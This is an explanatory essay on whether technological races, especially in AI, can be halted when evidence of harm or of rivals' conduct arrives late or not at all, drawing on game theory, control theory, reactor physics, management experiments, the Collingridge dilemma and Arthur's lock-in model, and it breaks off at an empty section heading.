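# Whether technological races can be halted when feedback arrives too late or not at all

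## What counts as a technological race, and what stopping one involves

A technological race is a competition in which each side's gain from a technology depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. The space race between the United States and the Soviet Union is a familiar example, and politicians and executives now describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race too. If one competitor comes to think the technology is dangerous and stops, the others may carry on. To stop the race, the competitors need evidence of the danger and some reason to believe that their rivals will stop too. Information about either can come late or never, and people can block it. The same difficulty arises in industrial safety, arms control, biology and AI.

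### Races and ordinary competition

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, reserve the term "technological race" for a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company to develop the technology. Most firms don't compete this way. A bakery that makes good bread can earn a living whether it opened a year before its neighbour or a year after. The reward for being first can come from patents or secrecy, from customers who find it hard to switch, or from early access to scarce hardware and talent. Askell et al. concede that being first may not bring an advantage. Late entrants can use the front-runner's research and wait for the market and regulation to settle, and some of the studies they cite find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. When they do, a company has less to gain from sacrificing safety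 for speed.

The dependence on relative position is more direct with weapons. Arms increase a state's power relative to an adversary, as Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), so the adversary has to keep pace to maintain its own.

Writers disagree about whether a race needs a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, hold that it does, noting that "there is no GDP race". For AI, they take the finish line to be a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. Askell and colleagues allow for perpetual races, in which competitors try to stay ahead but there is no finish line. The definition used here covers both kinds, but a race with a finish line ends by itself, perhaps badly, while a perpetual race continues until the competitors halt it or one of them gets so far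 ahead that the rest give up.

Racing also changes how much danger people will accept. In the tournament experiments reviewed in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often took greater risks when their chance of winning was low or when the prize went mostly to the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that government officials who find falling behind a rival unacceptable might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology.

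Calling something a race therefore implies a good deal, and the blogger Scott Alexander thinks most people who use the word have not noticed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he writes that Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power did not change and every developed country now has it. Benz and Ford made fortunes from cars, yet Toyota and Tesla matter as much today. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. Stealth was a matter of degree, and the rivals of America, which had the stealth bomber, simply had somewhat less stealthy planes. Alexander groups AI with the bomber, except for a system that crossed some threshold and then improved itself so fast that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight. He adds that its makers would have no time to correct it between versions, so safety work would be most urgent in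 the only scenario where winning is crucial.

This is a good argument against using the word "race" loosely. It is weaker as a test of what counts as a race, because a lead can be worth having without being decisive. Alexander allows that a better bomber might tip a badly timed war, and that possibility is enough to make two air forces hurry. His exception also looks less remote than when he wrote, before GPT-5 was released. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI as beginning to accelerate its own development, and reported OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern". Such a system is still some way short of a runaway process, and Alexander's main reason for doubt, that computing power is often the limiting resource, may still hold.

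People can race without a good reason. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They really are competing, but that is no evidence that winning at chess earns a prize. She also describes cities hauling wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, with nobody sure what is inside. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that an American advocate of racing has to defend: that an AI conferring a decisive advantage is possible, that American possession of it would be good for America, that America could build it soon enough, and that trying remains the best policy once rivals have reacted. The last claim can be false even if the others are true. Some of the most vocal advocates also have a commercial stake. Transformer's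 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

Competitors act on the gain they expect, so a mistaken belief in a prize can sustain a race as well as a correct one. A race based on such a mistake is still real for anyone trying to stop it, but persuasion alone could end some of these races.

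### Slowing, stopping and going back

A slowdown, a pause and a halt are different acts with different effects, though public argument about AI uses the terms almost interchangeably. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the differences exact with a model in which two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate *g*, also between zero and one. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm rises above the threshold. The hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet) does not fall as that firm gets further above it.

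Pacing means developing no faster than safety work advances. In the model, firms that have reached the threshold then move along it at speed *g* and run no risk. Stopping means reducing speed to zero. If only the follower stops, the frontier is unaffected. If only the leader stops, the frontier stays where it is until the follower catches up, so the delay lasts only as long as the leader's head start. A halt means that every competitor able to advance the technology stops.

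Stopping leaves in place what the competitors have already built. If the frontier is a distance *D* above the threshold when everyone stops, safety work advancing at rate *g* needs a time of *D*/*g* to catch up, and the danger lasts until it does. For example, if the distance is 10 units and safety advances half a unit a month, catching up takes 20 months. At a steady hazard of 1 per cent a month, the chance of disaster in that time is about 18 per cent. Only reversal, the removal of existing capability, would shorten the exposure. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) draws a similar practical conclusion, that once developers have trained a dangerous system, limits on training matter less and governments would have to restrict running it.

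Most of the political argument is about the gap between a unilateral stop and a halt. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The companies reason the same way about one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found their leaders increasingly agreeing that progress may soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition that summer asking the US government to support an international effort. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

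Those tools are distinct from the decision to use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines a Halt as a global moratorium that lasts until the field has justified confidence that it can resume safely, and an Off Switch as the technical, legal and institutional machinery for imposing one on demand. A government could want an Off Switch while opposing a Halt. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a durable halt must restrict computing power, algorithms and data together, since progress in one would otherwise offset limits on another.

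### News of harm and news of rivals

Harm feedback is evidence that a technology is dangerous, which comes from developing or using it. Rival feedback is evidence of what competitors are building, or that they have stopped. A competitor can have one without the other. For example, a laboratory may be quite sure that its product is hazardous but not know what a rival laboratory is doing.

Each kind can fail in the same ways, and the failures call for different remedies:

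| | Harm feedback | Rival feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Late: it arrives after the decision it should have informed | Sunburn reddens the skin hours after the bather should have gone indoors | A shopkeeper sets prices by a neighbour's catalogue from last season |
| Missing: no signal comes before the harm is complete | Carbon monoxide, which has no smell, fills a bedroom while the household sleeps | Bidders in a sealed auction learn of one another's offers only when the house is sold |
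| Severed: someone or something blocks a signal that was or could have been available | A tenant takes the battery out of the smoke alarm | Neighbours agree to stop watering their lawns in a drought, and one puts up a high fence |

Late feedback can still inform the next decision, if there is one. It also gives rise to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it does. When feedback is missing, people have only foresight to rely on. Severed feedback is the only one of these failures that somebody may be causing on purpose, and restoring it can mean overcoming resistance.

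### The stages of a stop

Between the first trace of danger and a race at rest lie several steps:

1. Signal: the danger, or a rival's conduct, leaves a trace that someone could observe.
2. Detection: an instrument or a person picks it up.
3. Recognition: people with the power to act understand what it means.
4. Decision: they resolve to stop.
5. Execution: the work actually ceases, which may involve cancelling contracts, shutting plants or switching off machines.
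6. Confirmation: each competitor establishes that the others have stopped.

Economists have long divided policy in much this way. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman split the delay in any government response to a slump into the time before officials recognise the need to act, the time before they act, and the time before the action has an effect. He warned that long and variable delays could make a policy worsen the swings it was supposed to damp. He also suspected, while calling the analysis highly conjectural, that the measures a government can adopt fastest tend to be the slowest to work, so time saved at one stage may be lost at another. His scheme has no confirmation stage, because a treasury fighting a recession does not need to know whether a rival treasury has stopped its work.

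The delays add up, from the first detectable signal to the moment development stops, and the early stages can take a surprising share of the total. For example, Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong* reproduces the British Highway Code's table, which gives a car at 30 miles an hour 9 metres of thinking distance and 14 metres of braking distance, 23 in all. The Code assumes that thinking takes 0.67 seconds. The Transport Research Laboratory reviewed the academic literature for the road-safety charity Brake and put the average at 1.5 seconds, which adds 11 metres, according to Brake's *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*. The car travels nearly half as far again, even though its braking distance is unchanged. In a race the equivalent is overshoot, the distance that development goes beyond the point at which the competitors would have wanted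 to stop.

If each competitor refuses to stop without proof that the others are stopping, the time needed to get that proof is part of the total delay. If they stop on trust, confirmation comes afterwards and determines whether the stop lasts.

A stage can also fail outright, in which case speed at the other stages doesn't help. Excellent sensors are useless if nobody in authority believes the readings, or if nobody can carry out a decision to stop, even a unanimous one. If six stages each had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, all six would succeed only 53 per cent of the time. This figure only illustrates how quickly modest weaknesses compound, because real stages are unlikely to be independent. For example, a government that does not want to stop will also be slow to recognise reasons for stopping.

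### Too late, or against each side's interest

People say that a race "cannot be stopped" both when the competitors could stop but don't want to go first, and when they can no longer stop at all. Suppose two cars are heading for a cliff at 30 miles an hour, and the driver who brakes last wins a prize. At 60 metres from the edge, both drivers can stop comfortably, but neither wants to brake first. At 20 metres, neither can stop in time, even if both want to.

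Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the 60-metre case for AI as a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers show only the order of preference, with A's result first:

| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A does not race | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to mutual racing (2 each). But A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 rather than 3 if B holds back and 2 rather than 0 if B races. The same holds for B. A halt is therefore possible and would benefit both sides, but joining it is against each side's interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the table as how advocates of racing see the situation and reject it, arguing that racing raises catastrophic risks even for the likely winner and that a lead may not bring domination.

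If the table is accurate, rival feedback cannot produce a halt by itself, because a competitor who learns that the other has stopped gains by continuing to race. Something else, such as a penalty, has to change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues use a looser definition of a collective action problem, in which each party prefers to defect given what it expects the others to do. Expectations can change with evidence, so under this definition reliable news that a rival has stopped may be enough to produce a halt.

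As in the 20-metre case, a halt is physically too late when the total delay is longer than the time left before the harm is complete. How early that point comes depends partly on preparation. Barnett and colleagues describe a "Last-minute Wake-up" plan for a world whose leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. It begins with an emergency response, followed by worldwide monitoring of computing power. The plan depends on the first great harm being survivable and on somebody having already built the means of shutting things down. They warn that without a serious effort now, halting will be difficult later "even if there is will to do so".

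One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that a single owner controlled all the competitors and had the same evidence of danger. If that owner could not stop in time either, no treaty or change of incentives would make the halt soon enough. If the owner could, the obstacle lies between the competitors. Their interests may conflict, or they may be unable to confirm quickly enough that the others have stopped. In the second case, each would stop if the others did, but the danger arrives before the proof, so even a halt that everyone wants comes too late.

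So a halt is still possible when the total delay fits within the time remaining and each competitor prefers to stop, given what it expects the others to do. The question is how feedback that is late, missing or severed affects each condition.

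## How the speed of growth and the length of delay decide whether a stop comes in time

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues on how long population and industry could keep growing, retells a French riddle for children. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a whole pond in 30 days, choking everything else in the water. On what day does it cover half? The answer is the twenty-ninth. An owner who needs three days to notice the lily, find a boat and cut it back has to begin while seven-eighths of the pond is still clear and there seems to be no hurry.

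### The latest useful warning

The owner's problem gives a general condition for a stop. Suppose a quantity doubles every *T* months, and the total delay is *L* months. The quantity doubles *L*/*T* times during that delay. If it stood at *S* when the signal appeared, it stands at *S* × 2^(*L*/*T*) when growth ceases. To keep it within a limit *M*, the signal must appear while

*S* ≤ *M* / 2^(*L*/*T*)

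| Total delay | Doubling time | Doublings before growth ceases | Latest useful signal | Final level if the signal appears only at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 1 | 1/2 of the limit | 2 times the limit |
| 12 months | 4 months | 3 | 1/8 of the limit | 8 times the limit |
| 12 months | 2 months | 6 | 1/64 of the limit | 64 times the limit |
| 6 months | 2 months | 3 | 1/8 of the limit | 8 times the limit |

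Whether a stop comes in time depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. If growth becomes twice as fast, the competitors have to stop in half the time to be as safe as before.

Better instruments gain little time when growth is fast. A sensor that detects the danger at half the previous level gains one doubling time, which is four months in the second row of the table and two months in the third. To gain a year at a two-month doubling time, the sensor would have to be 64 times as sensitive. Deciding a month sooner saves a month at any rate of growth, and it prevents more overshoot when growth is faster.

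The formula assumes that growth continues at full speed until it stops. If growth tapers off instead, the signal can come later. For example, if growth winds down steadily over the last four months of a 12-month delay, those months add only as much growth as two months at full speed, and the signal can come at a little under one-fifth of the limit instead of one-eighth. If growth accelerates, the signal must come earlier. If the doubling time falls from four months to two halfway through the delay, the quantity doubles four and a half times, and the signal has to come at about one twenty-third of the limit. A plan based on the earlier pace would let the quantity reach nearly three times the limit.

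The limit may also move. If the technology doubles every four months and safety work every year doubles the level people can tolerate, then during a 12-month delay the technology doubles three times and the limit doubles once. The delay therefore uses up only two doublings of the margin, and a signal is early enough if it comes when the technology is at one-quarter of the present limit.

The main dispute over *The Limits to Growth* was about how fixed its limits were. The book used a computer model that linked population, industrial output, food, resources and pollution. In its standard run, which assumed no great change in policy, population and industry grew past what the planet could support and then collapsed during the twenty-first century. Delays were a large part of the cause. Some pollutants take years to cause harm, and a population keeps growing for decades after birth rates fall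 because so many people in it have yet to have children. Critics, many of them economists, replied that rising prices and new technology would push the limits back and slow the use of scarce resources. If they were right, the book's dates were wrong and its limits were too rigid. The arithmetic of delay still applies when a limit moves, but the growth rate must then be measured relative to the limit.

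### Steering by old readings

A stop happens once, while steering means repeatedly adjusting a quantity to keep it near a target. Pacing is a kind of steering, since developers would have to keep matching their speed to the progress of safety work.

Delays can also cause overcorrection. The Systems Thinker's *Balancing Loops with Delays* describes a factory that is already at full capacity when orders increase. Managers start to expand the plant, but the backlog keeps growing while they build. By the time the new capacity is ready, they have an inflated backlog to work off, so they overshoot the capacity they need, then cut back and may undershoot it.

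Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies such corrections, has an exact result for the simplest case:

*x*′(*t*) = *a*·*x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t* − τ)

Here *x* is the distance from the target and *x*′ is its rate of change. The first term is growth at rate *a*, which enlarges any deviation. The second is a correction of strength *k*, proportional to a reading τ months old. With up-to-date readings, any *k* greater than *a* brings the deviation back to zero. But *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves that no value of *k* works once the delay reaches 1/*a*. The doubling time is about 0.69/*a*, so the delay has to be less than about 1.44 doubling times, or 5.8 months if the doubling time is four months.

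To see roughly why, suppose *k* equals *a*, so that the correction would exactly cancel the growth if the reading were current. Now let the deviation drift upwards by one unit a month. A reading τ months old is τ units too low, so the correction falls short by *a*·τ units a month, and this shortfall becomes the new drift. Each drift is therefore *a*·τ times the last, so the movement dies away if *a*·τ is less than 1 and speeds up if it is more than 1.

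A stronger correction overcomes the drift but causes swings, because it goes on pushing for a time after the deviation has reached zero. Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, gives the exact limit for each strength of correction, building on earlier work by Hayes. In the notation used here, the longest tolerable delay is arccos(*a*/*k*)/√(*k*² − *a*²), which gives these values:

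| Strength of correction (*k* as a multiple of *a*) | Longest tolerable delay, in doubling times | With a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.35 | 5.4 months |
| 2 | 0.87 | 3.5 months |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.6 months |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.9 months |

Correcting much harder in response to alarming but old news can destabilise a system that a gentler correction would have kept steady. But a correction only slightly stronger than the growth takes a long time to remove a deviation.

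Competitors can therefore be able to stop in time even when they cannot control their pace by reacting to delayed readings. With a 12-month delay and a four-month doubling time, for example, the delay is about twice the ceiling, so no correction of this kind will hold the quantity near a target. A full stop would still work if the signal came when the quantity was at one-eighth of the limit.

The ceiling applies to one simple rule, and better rules can raise it. *Effects of Roots of Maximal Multiplicity on the Stability of Some Classes* (2020) combines two measurements that also reflect corrections already made, and its method works for delays up to 2/*a*, or nearly three doubling times. One of its examples has a growth rate of 1 and a delay of 1.5, which is too long for the simple rule. Delays also vary within a real organisation, where some news takes a day and some takes a year. Bernard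 (2009) argues in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* that such a mixture is no more destabilising than a single delay with the same average. A planner who assumes that all news arrives with the average delay is therefore being cautious.

### Acting on a forecast

A predictive controller removes the ceiling. It estimates the present state, adds the effect of corrections already on their way, and calculates where the system will be when a new correction takes effect. It then chooses the correction for that future state. Kunisch and Rodrigues show that, with exact information, the system behaves after the first delay as if there were no delay. *Rapid stabilizability of infinite-dimensional control systems with time delays* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the class of systems it studies. If a controller can bring the undelayed system under control at any desired speed,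 a controller that also uses the system's recent history can do the same for the delayed one.

Even so, nothing restrains growth during the first delay. If that delay is 12 months and the doubling time is four, the deviation grows eightfold before any correction arrives. The forecast magnifies mistakes by the same factor. An error of one unit in estimating the present state grows to eight units a year ahead, or 64 if the doubling time is two months. A mistake about the growth rate can be just as serious. Someone who believes the doubling time is four months when it is three will forecast half the true level a year ahead.

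Kunisch and Rodrigues reject a controller that calculates its whole plan at the start without taking further readings, because a small initial error can grow until the plan is useless. Their controller makes a new forecast from each new reading. It keeps the system within a distance of the target proportional to the error in its estimates, so it still depends on good measurement.

These results apply to societies only by analogy. Writers have used related equations for politics, as Lewis Fry Richardson did for arms races, but the mathematics here assumes a single controller who measures a single quantity, knows how it grows, and can push it down as well as up. A technological race has several controllers who want different things, have no agreed unit for what they are trying to control, and may have no practical way to remove a capability that already exists. Policy should therefore not rest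 on the figure of 1.44 doubling times. But in both cases, a delay is long or short only relative to the doubling time, and a forecast can make up for late feedback only to the extent that it is accurate.

### Why a reactor can be controlled

In nuclear reactors, delay can also help. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases 2.43 neutrons on average, and some of these go on to split other nuclei. If each fission leads to exactly one more, the power is steady. More than 99 per cent of the neutrons are prompt, meaning they emerge almost instantly. The other 0.65 per cent or so are delayed, because fragments of the split nuclei release them milliseconds to minutes later.

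Suppose the operators adjust a reactor so that each fission leads to 1.001 more, and that a prompt neutron takes a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, a typical figure for a water-cooled reactor. After a small initial jump, the power doubles in roughly 40 seconds. If all the neutrons were prompt, it would double every 0.07 seconds and increase about 22,000-fold in one second. The actual growth is slower because it depends on the tiny minority of neutrons that are delayed. The prompt neutrons alone would produce only about 0.9945 new fissions for each old one, so the chain reaction would die out without the delayed ones.

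Control rods slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons, and in an emergency they take a few seconds to drop into the core. When the power is doubling every 40 seconds, it rises by about 5 per cent in three seconds, so the rods arrive in time. But if each fission leads to more than about 1.0065 others, a threshold called prompt criticality, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. One-tenth of a per cent beyond it, the doubling time falls to about 0.07 seconds. The power would then double 43 times in three seconds, growing roughly ten trillion times. By the stop formula, the warning would have to come at one ten-trillionth of the power the reactor can withstand. The heat would wreck the core long before the rods arrived.

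Some research reactors can survive briefly passing this point. Operators of the American TRIGA design do it deliberately to produce a pulse of power. The fuel becomes less reactive within thousandths of a second as it heats up, which stops the surge without the delay of a sensor or control rod. Designers can therefore make a very fast process safe by building in an equally fast brake.

A delay in the growth process lengthens the doubling time, while a delay in the control adds to the time needed to stop. Technologies often have helpful delays in their growth, such as the years it takes to build a factory or complete a clinical trial, and a compulsory waiting period between successive AI models would be an artificial one. If developers automate a slow step in their work but regulators take as long as before to reach a decision, the technology becomes harder to stop, even though nobody has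 weakened the controls.

To limit the speed of growth, a slow step must also be indispensable. In a reactor beyond prompt criticality, the delayed neutrons still emerge late, but the chain reaction can grow without them. Similarly, a waiting period would protect nobody if developers could make the same progress by a route it did not cover.

### How people manage delayed systems

Engineers can calculate the right correction, but people who run firms or governments mostly rely on judgement. Psychologists and management researchers have tested how well judgement works when actions take time to have an effect.

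Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, had 49 people each manage the part of a simulated economy that produces capital goods such as machinery. They included students at MIT, economists, scientists and business executives, including several company presidents. The simulation ran for 36 rounds, each representing two years, and in each round the participant decided how much new capital to order. The capital took time to build, and ordering it added to the demand that the participant was trying to meet. The screen displayed every variable, and there was no time limit. The only unknown was how much the rest of the economy would order. Those orders rose from 450 units to 500 in the third round and stayed there.

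Sterman scored each participant by the average gap between the production they needed and the capacity they had. The best possible score was 19, with balance restored after five rounds. The average score was 591, which is 31 times the optimum, or about 23 times without one extreme case. Only four participants restored balance before the end, and the best participant's score was still more than four times the optimum.

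When total demand for capital rose by 10 per cent, one typical participant tripled the usual order. The new orders added to demand, so the shortage got worse and the participant ordered still more. After ten years the participant slashed orders, but capital already on order kept arriving and raised capacity past 1,600 units, when demand required little more than 500. Orders fell to zero, and capacity declined for 24 years as capital wore out, until it was too low and a second boom began.

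Much of this happened because participants corrected shortages too aggressively, which corresponds to a large *k* in the delayed equation, and because many of them ignored what they had already ordered. In 27 of the 49 trials, Sterman found no reliable sign that outstanding orders had influenced the participant's decisions. The decision to cut orders bears most directly on a halt. If work already under way continues to deliver after the decision to stop, the time it takes to run out is part of the total delay, and many participants did not allow for that time.

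Sterman ran the participants' average decision rule on a computer, and it produced the same wild cycles. The rule worked well once he removed the link between orders and demand, so the participants' behavior would have been sensible if their orders had not affected demand. A competitor in a race makes a similar mistake if it speeds up assuming that its rivals' pace will stay the same.

The beer game adds several decision-makers. MIT developed it to teach management students, and Sterman used it as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987). Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each orders beer from the next player up the chain and waits at least three weeks for it. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players try to keep the team's total cost low without discussing their plans. Customers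 buy four cases a week until the fifth week, and eight a week from then on.

Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11, with 44 players, that had no serious bookkeeping errors. He notes that this slightly favoured the people who understood the game best. Even so, their teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had. Weekly customer demand rose by four cases, but the breweries' orders rose by an average of 28, to a peak of 32. On average, players took account of only 34 per cent of the beer they had ordered but not received. Sterman compares this to ordering another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first has not yet arrived.

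Players could do better by counting the beer they had already ordered. One brewery player ignored it and magnified the distributor's surge almost threefold. Another counted all of it and, despite facing an even larger surge, ordered slightly less than the distributor's peak. This player stopped increasing orders before the backlog was at its worst, because enough beer was already on its way. But most players did not see their own part in the swings. When Sterman asked them afterwards to draw the pattern of customer demand, most drew a rise and a fall, and some refused to believe that demand had been steady.

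In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) repeated a version of the game in which every player knew the distribution from which customer demand would come. Orders still swung more widely further up the chain, so ignorance of demand is not the whole explanation. Delay and poor judgement can together damage a resource even when there is no race for it. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Erling Moxnes gave each participant sole control of a simulated fish stock, so nobody had to catch fish before somebody else did, and participants still tended to build too many boats.

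The evidence that longer delays make people perform worse is less consistent. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) had students manage an inventory while their production affected later sales either weakly or strongly, and either at once, after two periods or after four. Stronger effects led to worse results, but the length of the delay made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that delay is harmless, because only nine students completed the study and the delay applied only to production's effect on sales, not to its effect on the inventory. Researchers have since varied delays in many such tasks, including in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), and many of these studies report that longer delays worsen performance.

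### Experience and institutions

One objection is that the players were amateurs. A session of the beer game lasts about 90 minutes, including the explanation. Players have no staff, forecasts or standing procedures, and the rules forbid them to plan together. A real company has an order book, and a real reactor has trained operators and an automatic shutdown system. Sterman himself writes that it is "not credible" that managers forget what they have on order.

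Diehl's students improved with practice over their 13 trials, and in 41 per cent of all trials their costs were within 50 per cent of the optimum. Sterman gives the example of people new to alcohol, who drink too much because each drink takes time to have an effect. Most learn to allow for the delay, because the results are soon obvious and they can try again the next weekend. Learning is harder when the results take years, since a manager may have changed jobs before they arrive. The title of *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* suggests that delay can even lead people to learn the wrong lesson.

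Other experiments indicate what kind of help people need. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (1993), participants managed simulated software projects. Earlier studies had found that showing people the results of their decisions did not improve their performance. Participants who received cognitive feedback, which explains how the parts of a system affect one another, did best, followed by those who received guidance in advance. People need more than awareness of the difficulty. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), participants' explanations of their decisions showed that they had noticed the complications in the task but couldn't deal with them in either of the two feedback formats tested.

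So the experiments do not show that a well-prepared institution would fail in the same way. They do suggest that it would need to keep explicit records of what is already under way and rehearse on a simulator beforehand, because competitors developing a dangerous technology might get only one attempt at stopping it. The task was also easier in the laboratory in one respect, because every player in a brewery team had a reason to want steady orders, whereas competitors in a race also want to stay ahead.

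Swings in American industrial production from 1947 to 1987 got larger moving from consumer goods to raw materials, as they do in the beer game. The same mistakes could explain this pattern, but so could other causes. Sterman's explanation for real markets is that outstanding orders are scattered among many competitors who know little about one another's plans. He points out that several of the most unstable markets, such as commercial construction and machine tools, combine this ignorance with long building times. An industry can therefore overshoot even if every firm keeps perfect records of its own projects.

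## Industrial harms discovered after the industry had grown

In many industries, harm becomes visible only after many people have used a product for a long time. By then, stopping costs more than it would have at the start. Asbestos, leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans all became large industries before governments acted against them. In each case, some of the delay came from late evidence and some from people who did not want to act on the evidence they had.

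### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can change a technology early on, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time they do, control has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have altered how they built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. When the damage became plain decades later, cars had become very difficult to change.

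Collingridge called the cause of this difficulty entrenchment. Other technologies adapt to the first one, so changing it means changing them too. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list other obstacles that he identified and later writers have tended to neglect. Experts who work for an industry may shield it from criticism. Competition can narrow people's ideas, so that rivals all try to perfect the same design instead of exploring others. Planners can also entrench a technology through their own forecasts, in what Collingridge called the hedging circle. For example, an electricity industry expects demand to grow and builds extra capacity in case it does. Consumers then find uses for the extra power, and the forecast appears to have been right.

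Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. He did not think better prediction would solve the problem. Many small power stations, for example, are more corrigible than a few giant ones. Giant stations may produce cheaper electricity, but they take longer to build and tie up more capital, so more is lost if they prove a mistake. He accepted that flexibility is usually expensive. He examined tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle in these terms.

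Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on flexibility without some idea of what may go wrong. In 1908 people could not have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes or the harm the fumes would do. The mistakes might also be rare or trivial. When time is short, as in the race to the moon, a less flexible design may be the reasonable choice. Croy would include some corrigible options among those under development and use prediction within its limits, since it is often fairly useful. Someone introducing an electric car in 1990, for example, could foresee its effects much better than the carmakers of 1908 could foresee the effects of theirs.

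This is a good objection to pursuing flexibility no matter what has to be given up for it. But people can often tell which of two designs would take longer to undo, even if they have no idea why they might want to. The moon example is more troubling, because competitors in a race are nearly always short of time and will be reluctant to give up speed for flexibility.

Other critics question the dilemma. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces it to assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and casts doubt on whether they still hold. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how they could gain influence over it. The assumption about knowledge looks particularly doubtful for asbestos and leaded petrol, since people warned about both while the industries were small.

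### How a market locks in

A technology can become hard to displace even if nobody defends it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), explains how with a simple model. Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each chooses one and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. For example, manufacturers may improve a machine as they gain experience with it.

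Suppose buyers are choosing between two technologies, A and B. Each buyer values their favourite at 20 and the alternative at 13, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. The first buyers take their favourite. Once A is four adopters ahead, its lead is worth 8, which outweighs the 7 by which some buyers prefer B. From then on everybody chooses A, and each purchase increases its lead.

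The order in which buyers arrive decides the winner. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. In this example, the walk ends when either technology is four adopters ahead. If A and B start level, they have equal chances, and the market locks in after 16 buyers on average. If A gets two adopters ahead, its chance of winning rises to three in four.

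In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur suggests that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in this way. Petrol gained its edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. His other main example, the QWERTY keyboard, is more disputed. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a superior rival layout was poor.

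Arthur's model has no harm in it, but adding one reproduces Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose somebody discovers that A will cost each new user 50 in damaged health. The table gives the choice facing the next buyer who naturally prefers B:

| Adopters when the news arrives | Value of A without the harm | Value of A with the harm | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of A, 1 of B | 23 | −27 | 22 | B |
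| 30 of A, 1 of B | 73 | 23 | 22 | A |
| 105 of A, 1 of B | 223 | 173 | 22 | A |

A loses its dominance if the news comes after six purchases, but keeps it if the news comes after 31. After 106, a government would have to pay the next buyer more than 150 to choose B. It could gradually reduce the payments, but would have to continue them for about 80 purchases before B could attract buyers without them. Arthur describes policy in such markets as a razor's edge, because a small subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing and a large one can drive out the winner.

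Lock-in is not inevitable. The two technologies can share the market if experience stops improving them. Buyers in Arthur's model choose separately, but a government can move everyone at once by banning A. Each new buyer then gets something worth 22 instead of 173, even after subtracting the harm from A's value, so the ban loses more value than it would have at the start.

### Momentum and sunk costs

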